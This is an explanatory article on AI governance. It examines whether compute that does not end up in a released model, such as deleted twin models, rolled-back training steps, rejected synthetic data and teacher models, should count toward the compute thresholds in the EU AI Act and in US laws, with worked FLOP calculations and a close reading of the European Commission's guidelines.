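# Whether compute used in training but absent from the deployed model should count toward regulatory thresholds

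## Training compute and the thresholds built on it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, governments in the European Union and the United States have used it to select models for special oversight. Once a model's training compute passes a fixed threshold, its developer takes on extra legal duties. Applying such a rule requires deciding which operations count toward the model. Suppose a developer trains two large models using 6 × 10^24 operations each, tests both, deletes the weaker one and releases the other. The European threshold for the most closely regulated models is 10^25 operations. The released model is the same whichever way the operations are counted, but the developer stays below the threshold if only that model's own training counts and exceeds it, with a total of 1.2 × 10^25, if the deleted model's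 training counts too.

Discarded compute is computation that a developer uses during development but whose direct results do not end up in the released model. The compute used to train the deleted model is the clearest example. Other examples are the compute used for training runs that fail partway through, small experiments, helper models that are never released, and synthetic training data that is filtered out. The legal texts treat these types of compute differently.

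### Counting the operations

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. In the forward pass, the computer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), performs multiplications and additions using the weights, and produces a guess at the next token. During training, the computer then compares this guess with the actual next token and, in the backward pass, works back through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. A parameter update then changes the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. Training repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens.

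Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measures the quantity of computation, while chip makers use a similar abbreviation for speed, in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over five weeks. In practice, they would take two or three times as long, since large training runs rarely get more than half of the top speed out of their chips.

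Developers seldom tally operations one by one. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that estimates the training compute of published models, relies where it can on a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training, counting repeats. The 6 is the sum of 2 operations per weight per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. The forward pass takes 2 because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4 because it requires two such calculations for each weight, one to pass the error back to the previous layer and one to work out how far the weight should move. A model that generates text without learning from it needs only the forward pass, so the lower figure of 2 applies wherever developers run one model to produce material for another.

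Take a recent case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model called V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active for any one token. (Engineers call this design a mixture of experts: the network sends each token through a small part of itself.) Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so they are the ones to enter into the formula. V4-Pro read 33 trillion tokens in its first and longest stage of training:

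6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is 3% below the European threshold. Mistakenly using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the calculation would give 3.2 × 10^26, far above the threshold.

Both of the formula's inputs describe the model being measured, so the result leaves out the compute used to train a deleted twin. To include the twin, a developer has to run the formula again with the twin's figures and add the results. Whether to do so depends on how training compute is defined. The other common method, which multiplies chips, hours and speed, also depends on that definition, because someone has to choose which hours to enter.

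### The stages of training

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. Post-training is everything that follows, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts (called rollouts), and parameter updates make the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Synthetic data is training material that a model wrote. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, often larger model, the teacher.

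Pre-training used to take far more compute than everything after it. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute. The highest share they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. These low shares were one of their reasons for advising regulators to measure only pre-training compute, but that advice soon became dated. Heim also worked on *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It still put fine-tuning at about 1% for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, but it put post-training at roughly 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers acknowledged that they probably would not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier.

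Reports from 2026 show that the share of training compute used after initial pre-training now varies widely. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an openly released European model, gives 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP for post-training out of a total of 5.7 × 10^22, well under 1%. In *Thomson* (2026), continued pre-training and one late stage of reinforcement learning together make up 85% of the 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP behind the larger model. A definition that stops at pre-training would barely change the total for EngGPT2 but could greatly reduce the one for Thomson.

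### What the thresholds trigger

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set in a law or guideline, above which a model is subject to additional duties. Heim and Koessler say it should serve as an "initial filter" that singles out a few models for a closer look. Tests of what those models can do should then determine which precautions they need.

The lowest of the main thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, which treat training compute above it as a sign that a model is general-purpose, meaning able to perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. At least 324 models had probably passed this threshold by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models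 will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The threshold is not conclusive, and the developers of EngGPT2 class their model as general-purpose although they count less than 10^23 FLOP.

Article 51(2) of the Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this class, and it can change the threshold. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 captures too many earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk.

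In the United States, the usual threshold is 10^26 operations. It first appeared in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with that much compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold. Both laws require covered developers to report serious safety incidents, and require the large companies among them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

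*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them base their duties on training compute and none on inference, the running of a finished model for its users. Whether a model crosses a threshold can therefore depend on where training is taken to begin and end.

### Why regulators chose compute

The main argument for basing thresholds on compute is that it tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its error in predicting text. Lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused and has more people relying on it. Heim and Koessler caution that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, because compute correlates only imperfectly with error, error with capability, and capability with risk. They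 add that the known scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so there is little empirical basis for adding the compute of later stages. There seems to be even less for adding the compute of a twin model that the developer deleted.

Compute also has the advantage of being known early, before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested. A developer plans the model's size and the amount of data before buying time on thousands of chips, and Erben and colleagues think the developer can usually tell one to three weeks before the final pre-training run whether the model will cross a threshold.

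A third advantage is that outsiders can check the figure. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without looking at the model or its data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the existing regimes as relying on figures that developers report themselves. Chip-hours also include everything that ran on the chips, so this check would count compute used for the deleted model along with the released one unless the developer supplied records to separate them.

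Finally, compute tracks cost. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold therefore applies to rich companies and spares universities and most start-ups. On this reasoning, the deleted twin's compute should count, since the developer paid for all of it. The argument from capability does not support counting it, at least if nothing the developer learned from the twin went into the released model.

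### Where the definition decides the outcome

For the largest models, the choice of definition doesn't affect whether they exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is fifty times the threshold, so a rule that excluded nine-tenths of it would still leave the model at five times the threshold. The definition also makes no difference for much smaller runs. The developers in *Thomson* calculated that their chips could have performed 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed throughout, about one-fourteenth of the threshold.

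The disputes concern the cases in between, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose pre-training alone falls only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP short of the threshold. After pre-training, DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to imitate them all. If this whole stage took only 1% of the pre-training compute, the total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold. If it took 20%, the share Erben and colleagues give for R1, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, and whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold may depend on whether the experts count. The formula is too rough to determine this, since even Epoch's most confident estimates allow for an error of up to a factor of three either way, but a developer that has to report a figure to a regulator must still put the model above or below the threshold.

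The problem is sharper for small models trained with large teachers. A small student takes little compute to train, but its teacher may have taken many times more. Epoch AI judges that three of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably below 10^25 because of their size. Counting the teacher's compute could reverse that kind of judgment for any small model that learned from a larger one. The same review, which covers models up to mid-2025, lists 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that Epoch thinks are below it, though it cannot rule out that they are above.

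It is uncertain whether some well-known models exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about two-thirds of the threshold. The model would exceed it if more than 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP of discarded compute also counted, which is a little over half of Epoch's estimate. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so that model could fall on either side of the threshold.

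More models will approach these thresholds as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch's median projection for 10^26 is around 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek-R1 and its base model are a single entry. A regulator that treated each version as a separate model would have more models to classify.

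## What it means for compute to leave no trace

A released model is a file of weights whose size doesn't depend on how long the developer trained it, and nobody can tell from the file alone which operations produced it. The claim that some computation left no trace can therefore mean several things. It can mean that the computation left no physical trace, so that none of its results entered the chain of arithmetic that ends in the released weights. It can also mean that the weights would have been the same without the computation, or that they would have been different but the model just as capable. A deleted twin model leaves no physical trace in the released model, but whether the released weights would have been the same without it depends on what the developer would have done instead.

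### Five classes of operation

A developer's operations fall into five classes, according to how they connect to the released weights. Updates are the forward passes, backward passes and weight changes along the line of training that ends in the released model. Signals are computations that produce what the model learns from, such as synthetic text, scores for rollouts or a teacher model's outputs. Losing alternatives are samples, branches or whole models that a developer produces as candidates and then does not choose. Lessons are operations that affect the model only through what developers learn from them. Neutral operations make no difference to the result.

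The influence of a *lesson* is easier to underestimate than that of an *update* or a *signal*. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of openly released language models, describes how the developers set the batch size (the amount of text used for each parameter update) for their largest model. They first aimed for 67 million tokens. They then trained much smaller models with a scaled-down version of that batch and with about half as much, and the half-sized batches lowered the final training loss (the error in predicting text) by 2.7% to 5.1%. They therefore halved the target to 34 million. The large model contains no weights from the small ones, but every update in its pre-training used the batch size the developers chose from these tests.

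One computation can belong to several classes. For example, a deleted twin is a losing alternative, and it is also a lesson if the team learned anything from training it.

Idle hardware belongs to none of these categories. According to Erben and colleagues, language model training achieves 20% to 60% of a chip's top speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that could perform 10^25 FLOP at top speed performs 4 × 10^24, and the other 6 × 10^24 is unused capacity. The developer pays for that capacity, but no operations took place, so there is nothing to discard.

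Running a released model for its users is also separate. It often takes an enormous number of operations, but they happen after the weights are final, so they cannot have shaped them. If the developer later trains a new model on the outputs, those outputs become signals for the new model.

### Recalculating values to save memory

Activation recomputation is the standard example of a neutral operation. In the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate values, called activations, which the backward pass needs again. In a large model, they can take up more memory than the chips have. Engineers therefore store only some of them, such as the inputs to each block of layers, and recompute the rest by running each block forward again when the backward pass reaches it.

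A second forward pass adds 2 operations per weight per token to the usual 6, so the total rises by a third. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models for robots and other physical machines, also gives roughly 33% more FLOP per training step. That increase is enough to carry a model over a threshold. If DeepSeek had recomputed every block while pre-training V4-Pro (an assumption made only for the arithmetic), its chips would have performed about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9.7 × 10^24 to produce the same weights.

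Developers can avoid most of this extra computation. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) proposed recalculating only the parts of a layer that take a lot of memory but little arithmetic, which saved 70% of the activation memory for GPT-3. The K2-Horizon developers also recomputed selectively. Two companies could train identical models on identical data and perform different numbers of operations because one had more memory to spare. In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises leaving recomputation out of training compute because recomputing saves memory without making the model more capable.

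Calling this recalculation "neutral" is slightly generous, however, because the backward pass uses the recalculated values, so they leave a physical trace. They make no difference only in the sense that a run that stored the same values would end with the same weights, and even that requires recalculating them exactly. *Know What You Need* (Ahmed and Oyallon, 2026) presents a method that reduces computation by recalculating only the most important components of a layer. The resulting gradients, which determine how the weights change, closely match the exact ones but do not equal them, so a run that used this method would end with slightly different weights.

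### Four rules for counting

The update rule counts only compute that feeds directly into parameter updates of the deployed model, so its scope depends on what "directly" means. For doubtful techniques, Erben and colleagues count a computation if it either updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. On this version of the rule, compute used to score the model's own rollouts counts, while compute used to generate synthetic text that could train any model does not.

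The contribution rule counts all compute that contributed to the deployed model's capabilities. The European Commission uses it as the general rule in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), with a list of exceptions. The Commission exempts compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", although such lessons also contribute in the ordinary sense of the word.

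The purpose rule counts all compute spent on activities intended to enhance capabilities, a phrase from recital 111 of the EU AI Act. A failed experiment therefore counts if the developer ran it to improve the model, but a safety test that happens to improve the model does not. Since the rule applies to whole activities, it arguably also covers recomputation, which is part of pre-training.

The project rule counts all compute the developer used to develop the model, except for listed exemptions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose exempting open resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society.

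| | Update rule | Contribution rule | Purpose rule | Project rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signals | If they depend on the model's current state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Losing alternatives | No | If the selection needed them | Yes | Yes |
| Lessons | No | Yes in the ordinary sense; the Commission exempts them | If the aim was a better model | Yes |
| Neutral operations | No, though recomputation is arguable | No | If part of a capability-enhancing activity | Yes |

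The entries under the project rule are subject to its exemptions.

### Would the weights have been different?

One way to decide whether an operation matters is to ask whether the deployed weights would have differed without it. In some ordinary cases, this counterfactual test gives a different result from looking for a physical trace, even though it seems like a more careful version of the same test.

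Training steps that a developer undoes are one example of compute that leaves no trace in the deployed model. The loss sometimes jumps without warning during training, which engineers call a loss spike. Developers commonly respond by loading an earlier saved copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint, and training again from there. The K2-Horizon developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, each step being one parameter update. In the 450,000 steps of pre-training for their largest model, they went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times. One of these rollbacks followed a spike that began at step 84,114, when the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4. The run continued to step 84,547 before the developers resumed training from step 82,001.

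With 23 billion active parameters, each step took about 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP, so the roughly 2,500 erased steps took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 0.6% of the 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP used in the surviving pre-training. If all 40 rollbacks had been as deep as the deepest in their phase of training, the erased steps would equal 36% of the surviving steps, but the true share is presumably much lower. Published training curves can omit erased steps entirely. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the same series, shows a loss curve without the stretches the developers erased.

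Erased steps leave no physical trace, and the update rule excludes them because the weights they updated are not the ones released. Under the counterfactual test, the answer depends on why the developer returned to an earlier checkpoint. Steps lost to a hardware fault are among the clearest cases of training compute that leaves no trace. The system repeats them from the last checkpoint, so the model would have been the same if the lost steps had never run, apart from small differences between replays.

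A spike is different, since engineers may use the failed branch to decide what to do next. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on efficient training, the engineers who trained Google's PaLM model met roughly 20 spikes. They restarted training from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of data that triggered it. Without the failed steps, they would not have known which batch to skip, and the weights would have come out differently. The erased steps therefore pass the test, and they would pass even if skipping the batch did not prevent later spikes. In the experiments in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping the batch only delayed the next spike.

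Software can make the same decision by itself. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a training system that, when it detects a spike, skips the affected update and mixes its data into later batches. The skipped update never reaches the weights, but the model then trains on its remaining data in a different order. The Commission's exemption for lessons learnt by humans fits this case badly, because no human needs to learn anything.

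In pruning, a developer trains a network and then deletes the weights that seem to matter least, so that the model is smaller and takes less compute to run. Suppose a network has 10 billion weights, is trained on 1 trillion tokens and then loses half its weights. The deleted weights took part in the forward passes, so they affected the errors from which the surviving weights learned. Without them the released weights would have been different, and all four rules count the compute. The only pitfall is entering the size of the released model in the formula, which gives 3 × 10^22 FLOP instead of the 6 × 10^22 used to train the full network.

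Prediction heads are harder to judge. A head is the final part of a language model, which turns the model's internal values into a prediction of the next token. In multi-token prediction, as *AdaMTP* (2026) defines it, a shared network feeds a main head and several auxiliary heads that predict tokens further ahead. A developer who trains them all together can remove the auxiliary heads before release, but their errors have already shaped the shared network. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) describes a similar method that uses extra tokens instead of extra heads. The tokens improve what the model learns, and the model then runs without them. The method in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) depends even more on parts that are later discarded, because the earlier blocks of the network learn through small temporary networks.

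But extra heads can also be trained without changing the rest of the model. In *Accelerating OpenPangu Inference on NPU via Speculative Decoding* (2026), researchers froze the weights of an existing model and trained new heads on top to make it generate text faster. Deleting those heads restores the original model exactly, so the compute that trained them would fail the counterfactual test. If a model is released without its extra heads, an auditor could not tell from the model alone whether the rest of the network was frozen while they were trained. The training records would have to show this.

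The rules differ more on unlearning than on any of the other cases. Suppose a developer trains a model to find security flaws in software, decides the skill is too dangerous, and trains the model further until it loses the skill. The two rounds of training are unlikely to cancel exactly, so the weights probably differ from those of a model that never had the skill. The update rule counts both rounds, as do the Commission's guidelines, which include any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. A bare contribution rule counts a round only if it also improved something that survived. The purpose rule counts only the first round. So does the project rule with the exemptions Casper and colleagues propose, provided that the unlearning served only to reduce risk and did not make the model more capable in other ways.

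Whether the compute used in dropout leaves a trace depends on whether the test is applied to each arithmetic operation or to dropout as a whole. Dropout sets a random share of a network's intermediate values to zero at each training step, so that the network does not rely on any one of them. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the forward pass takes about 2 million operations per token. If dropout sets a tenth of the inputs to zero, about 200,000 of those operations multiply or add zeros. Skipping them would not change any result, so each fails the counterfactual test, although training without dropout would produce different weights. Casper and colleagues count the operations on zeros because the hardware performs them anyway and developers often use such methods to improve performance. For networks in which a fixed pattern sets some weights to zero, Erben and colleagues count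 only operations on the nonzero weights.

### From a yes or no to an amount

The counterfactual test counts far more compute than a search for physical traces would. It includes the small K2-Horizon models used to settle the batch size, and it can also include compute used by other developers. The first target for the batch size, 67 million tokens, followed that of DeepSeek-V3, which another developer had trained on a similar amount of text. If V3 had not existed, the K2-Horizon team might have started from a different figure and ended with different weights. Taken literally, the test would then count V3's training compute toward K2-Horizon's total.

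The test also lets in trivial causes. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, although the effect fades quickly as training goes on. An early operation that only shifted a rounding error could therefore pass. Even repeating the same stretch of training does not always give the same result. The K2-Horizon developers repeatedly restarted their largest model just before a spike, and of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there and one did not. A usable version of the test would have to specify how large a difference matters, and whether it must be in the weights or in what the model can do.

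In other cases the test excludes too much. If two teams in a company run the same experiment and reach the same conclusion, removing either experiment alone would not change the model, so neither passes the test, even though removing both would change it. The same problem arises when a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. The Commission counts all 100, reasoning that all of them were necessary. They were necessary as a group, but removing any one rejected sample would not have changed the 10 that were kept.

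The main problem with the test is that it gives a yes or no, while a threshold is a number of operations. Counting the full compute of everything that passes would give the same weight to an experiment that changed the model slightly as to an equally large one that transformed it. Weighting each computation by the difference it made would require converting improvements in a model into FLOP. Erben and colleagues considered such a conversion for auxiliary models, which help to train another model, and concluded that there is no reliable way to do it, even if someone could measure the improvement.

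## How European rules define training compute

The articles of the EU AI Act do not specify which operations count as training compute. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The word "cumulative" suggests adding several stages together, but the article does not list them. It also does not specify whether a run that produced a deleted twin of the released model counts as part of the released model's training.

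The legislators gave more detail in recital 111. Recitals are numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the cumulative amount covers all work before release that is "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". The recital gives three examples: pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

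These examples follow the words "such as", so the list is open, and an activity qualifies because of its purpose. The list includes generating synthetic data, which does not itself change the model's weights, so the definition cannot be limited to parameter updates. It is less clear what counts as "the model" when a developer pre-trains two candidates and discards one. Each run is meant to enhance the model being trained in it. The recital gives a reason to add the discarded candidate's compute to the chosen one's total only if the two are attempts at one model rather than separate models.

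### Two definitions in the guidelines

Paragraph 118 of the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives "training compute" two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute described in recital 111 of the AI Act. Developers must also use the cumulative figure when they check whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

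A developer near the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP uses a narrower definition of training compute than one near 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP for parameter updates and another 5 × 10^22 to generate private synthetic text for the model. Only the updates count toward the lower threshold, so the model stays below it. A developer that uses a hundred times as much compute for each has to add the two amounts, and its total of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the higher threshold.

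The Commission does not explain the difference, but it says the test for general-purpose models should be simple to check because many companies have to apply it. Counting parameter updates is easier than tracing everything that fed into the training data. However, the guidelines leave some cases unclear, such as whether generating rollouts contributes "directly" to the updates. This hardly matters at the higher threshold, where the wider definition covers rollouts anyway.

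The definition also affects companies that modify other developers' models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of discarded compute counts toward the original, the limit rises to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A wider definition can bring more original models under the Act's stricter duties while making companies that modify them less likely to take on a provider's duties.

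### What the Commission counts

In paragraph 119, the Commission quotes recital 111, concludes that an exhaustive list is not feasible, and adopts the contribution rule as its general rule. Compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters always counts.

This changes the test from whether the developer intended the compute to enhance the model's capabilities to whether the compute contributed to them. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a model for coding, finds that the model has become worse, and goes back to the earlier weights. The recital's wording covers this attempt because the developer intended to enhance the model. The Commission's general rule apparently does not cover it, because the attempt added nothing to the released model's capabilities. The opposite can happen when safety training accidentally improves a model's reasoning. The Commission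 presents its rule as an application of the recital and does not discuss these cases.

Paragraph 120 requires the provider to count the forward passes used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data it discarded, as in the earlier example of the 100 samples. For example, if a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, the forward passes take 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer keeps a tenth of the text and trains a model of the same size on it, the training takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the discarded text took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as training on the text the developer kept.

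The paragraph mentions only the passes that generate data. Developers often use another model to score the samples and decide which to keep. This scoring also helps improve the final model, so the general rule seems to include it.

Under paragraph 121, if a developer merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts toward the new model. If the developer with the twin models averaged their weights instead of deleting one, the compute used to train both would count, and the released model would exceed the threshold.

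### What the Commission leaves out

Paragraph 122 gives six examples of compute that providers "need not" include, and the Commission warns that the list may change as technology evolves. The first is compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which is exempt because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes the Commission's definition narrower than recital 111, which mentions synthetic data generation without distinguishing public from private data. Because the exemption is not limited to data that someone else produced, a developer could seemingly reduce its total by publishing its own dataset and no longer counting the compute used to generate it. Publishing only the 10 samples it kept might be enough to exempt the compute used to generate the 90 it rejected, because paragraph 120 applies only if the data used for training is private.

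Purely diagnostic work is also exempt, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The exemption no longer applies if the developer then trains the model on the failures the testers found, because the exercise has contributed to the model's capabilities.

The exemption for lessons learnt by humans has two examples: exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. The treatment of discarded synthetic data therefore depends on whether the developer keeps any of the samples. If it keeps 10 out of 100, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, but if it rejects all 100, the experiment has failed and that compute does not have to count.

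The count can depend on what the developer regards as one experiment. Suppose a developer writes 20 different prompts, generates five samples from each, and keeps all the samples from two prompts and none from the others. It must count all 100 samples if this was one experiment that selected the best 10, but only 10 samples if it was 20 experiments, 18 of which failed. The guidelines do not specify which description is right.

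Two more exemptions cover the training of parent models used in distillation (teacher models) and of auxiliary models such as reward models. Neither explicitly covers running these models. When a provider uses a teacher to generate private training text for a student, it must count the teacher's forward passes as synthetic data generation under paragraph 120. DeepSeek therefore need not count the compute used to train V4-Pro's separate expert models, as long as the final model learned from their outputs and did not take over their weights. It would still have to count the compute used to run the experts during distillation.

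The wording of these two exemptions is slightly too broad. They apply "whether or not" the parent or auxiliary model "coincides with the concerned model". In self-distillation, a model learns from the outputs of an earlier version of itself, so the parent's training includes the model's own pre-training. Taken literally, the exemption would let the developer exclude the compute used for that pre-training. That reading can hardly be right, because paragraph 119 requires providers to include all compute that contributed directly to updating the model.

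The last exemption is for recomputing activations to save memory. It matters mainly to providers that estimate compute from chip-hours, which the guidelines allow, because chip-hours include the time spent on recomputation and the provider would have to subtract it.

### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published its guidelines after consulting companies, researchers and civil society between 22 April and 22 May 2025. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, set out a preliminary approach in a working document, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. This approach counted activities toward cumulative compute if they were part of training the model or fed directly into it. It excluded activities before the "large pre-training run", including research, prototyping, smaller test runs and tuning hyperparameters (settings such as the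 batch size).

The final guidelines do not include the draft's cut-off date. Whether an experiment's compute counts now depends on how the experiment affected the model, and an early experiment is exempt if it helped only through what people learned from it. For most small test runs, the result is the same as under the draft, but it may differ when software does the tuning. Suppose a program trains 500 small models before the main run, picks the best settings and passes them on automatically. The draft excluded this compute because it came before the main run. Under the final text, the developer may have to count it, because the search contributed to the model's capabilities without teaching people anything.

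The most important clarification in the final text is that it exempts the training of teacher models. The AI Office's earlier passage on cumulative compute did not mention distillation, and its general wording could support either counting or excluding the teacher's training, because that training is not part of training the student but is necessary to produce the outputs the student learns from. The Commission added the exemptions for auxiliary models and recomputation at the same time.

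The guidelines also mention distillation in paragraph 23, which can cause confusion because that paragraph is about what counts as one model and does not change how compute is calculated. The Commission names distillation there as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it treats everything a provider develops from a large pre-training run as the same model. On this reading, a small student could fall under the same duties as its large teacher, even if the student's own compute is low, because the two are legally one model. It is unclear whether that holds for a student with a large pre-training run of its own. Any summary of the guidelines that adds the teacher's training compute to the student's contradicts paragraph 122.

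The rules on synthetic data also changed. The AI Office's draft counted the compute used to generate synthetic data even if the data was public, bought from a third party or generated with another company's model. It allowed reasonable estimates because a buyer may not know how many samples the seller rejected. The draft accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. In the final version, the Commission raised the accepted error to 30%, exempted public data, and stated that compute used to generate discarded data counts.

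The Commission raised the threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. It explained that the earlier reference examples below 10^23 came from non-commercial research groups and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

### The study for the Joint Research Centre

The Commission also had advice from 15 outside experts, whom its Joint Research Centre brought together between September 2024 and June 2025. The study by Erben and colleagues came from that group, though the centre states that the study does not represent the Commission's position. The researchers wanted a definition that would still work as training techniques changed, so they proposed including compute by default and allowing only exclusions that meet clear criteria.

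Their default is less inclusive than it sounds, because it covers only computation that meets one of the update rule's two tests. The computation must either update the final model's parameters or create inputs that depend on the model's current state. The second test exists because updates can be a tiny part of training. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues count the search because the positions it produced were useful for training only at the program's skill level at the time.

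Under the same tests, some steps of a single procedure can count while others do not. The researchers apply the tests to Tülu 405B, an openly documented language model that its developers trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Writing and grading the answers does not count, because other developers could reuse the results. Calculating how likely an earlier version of the model was to give each answer does count, because those figures are useless for training any other model. For 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, this calculation and the training on the answers together take about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original model.

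The researchers thought tracking such small amounts was excessive, so they added a 20% significance rule, which the Commission did not adopt. The rule would have let a provider leave techniques out of its detailed accounts if together they used less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asked for them. The researchers based the 20% on measurement error. Estimates based on hardware and estimates based on model size differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the two reduced the difference to about 18%, which they rounded up. If a provider could also have omitted these techniques from its total, a model trained with almost 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could have stayed below the threshold.

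The Commission also departed from the study on synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate any data that could train other models. They argue that auditors would struggle to recognise synthetic data in a dataset, and that a company generating data itself should not be worse off than one buying it. But they concede that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so the Commission could not follow their recommendation in full without contradicting the recital. The Commission's exemption for public data addresses part of their concern, but a company that buys private data still has to account for the compute used to generate it.

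| | Consultation draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Counts, including rejected samples | Excluded if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | No exception | Exempt | Excluded |
| Weights from earlier models | Count | Count | Count for merged models; for reused starting weights, only the largest source model |
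| Training a teacher | Not mentioned | Exempt | Excluded if the teacher's weights stay fixed |
| Small experiments before the main run | Excluded | Exempt if they help only through human lessons | Excluded |
| Abandoned full-size run | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |

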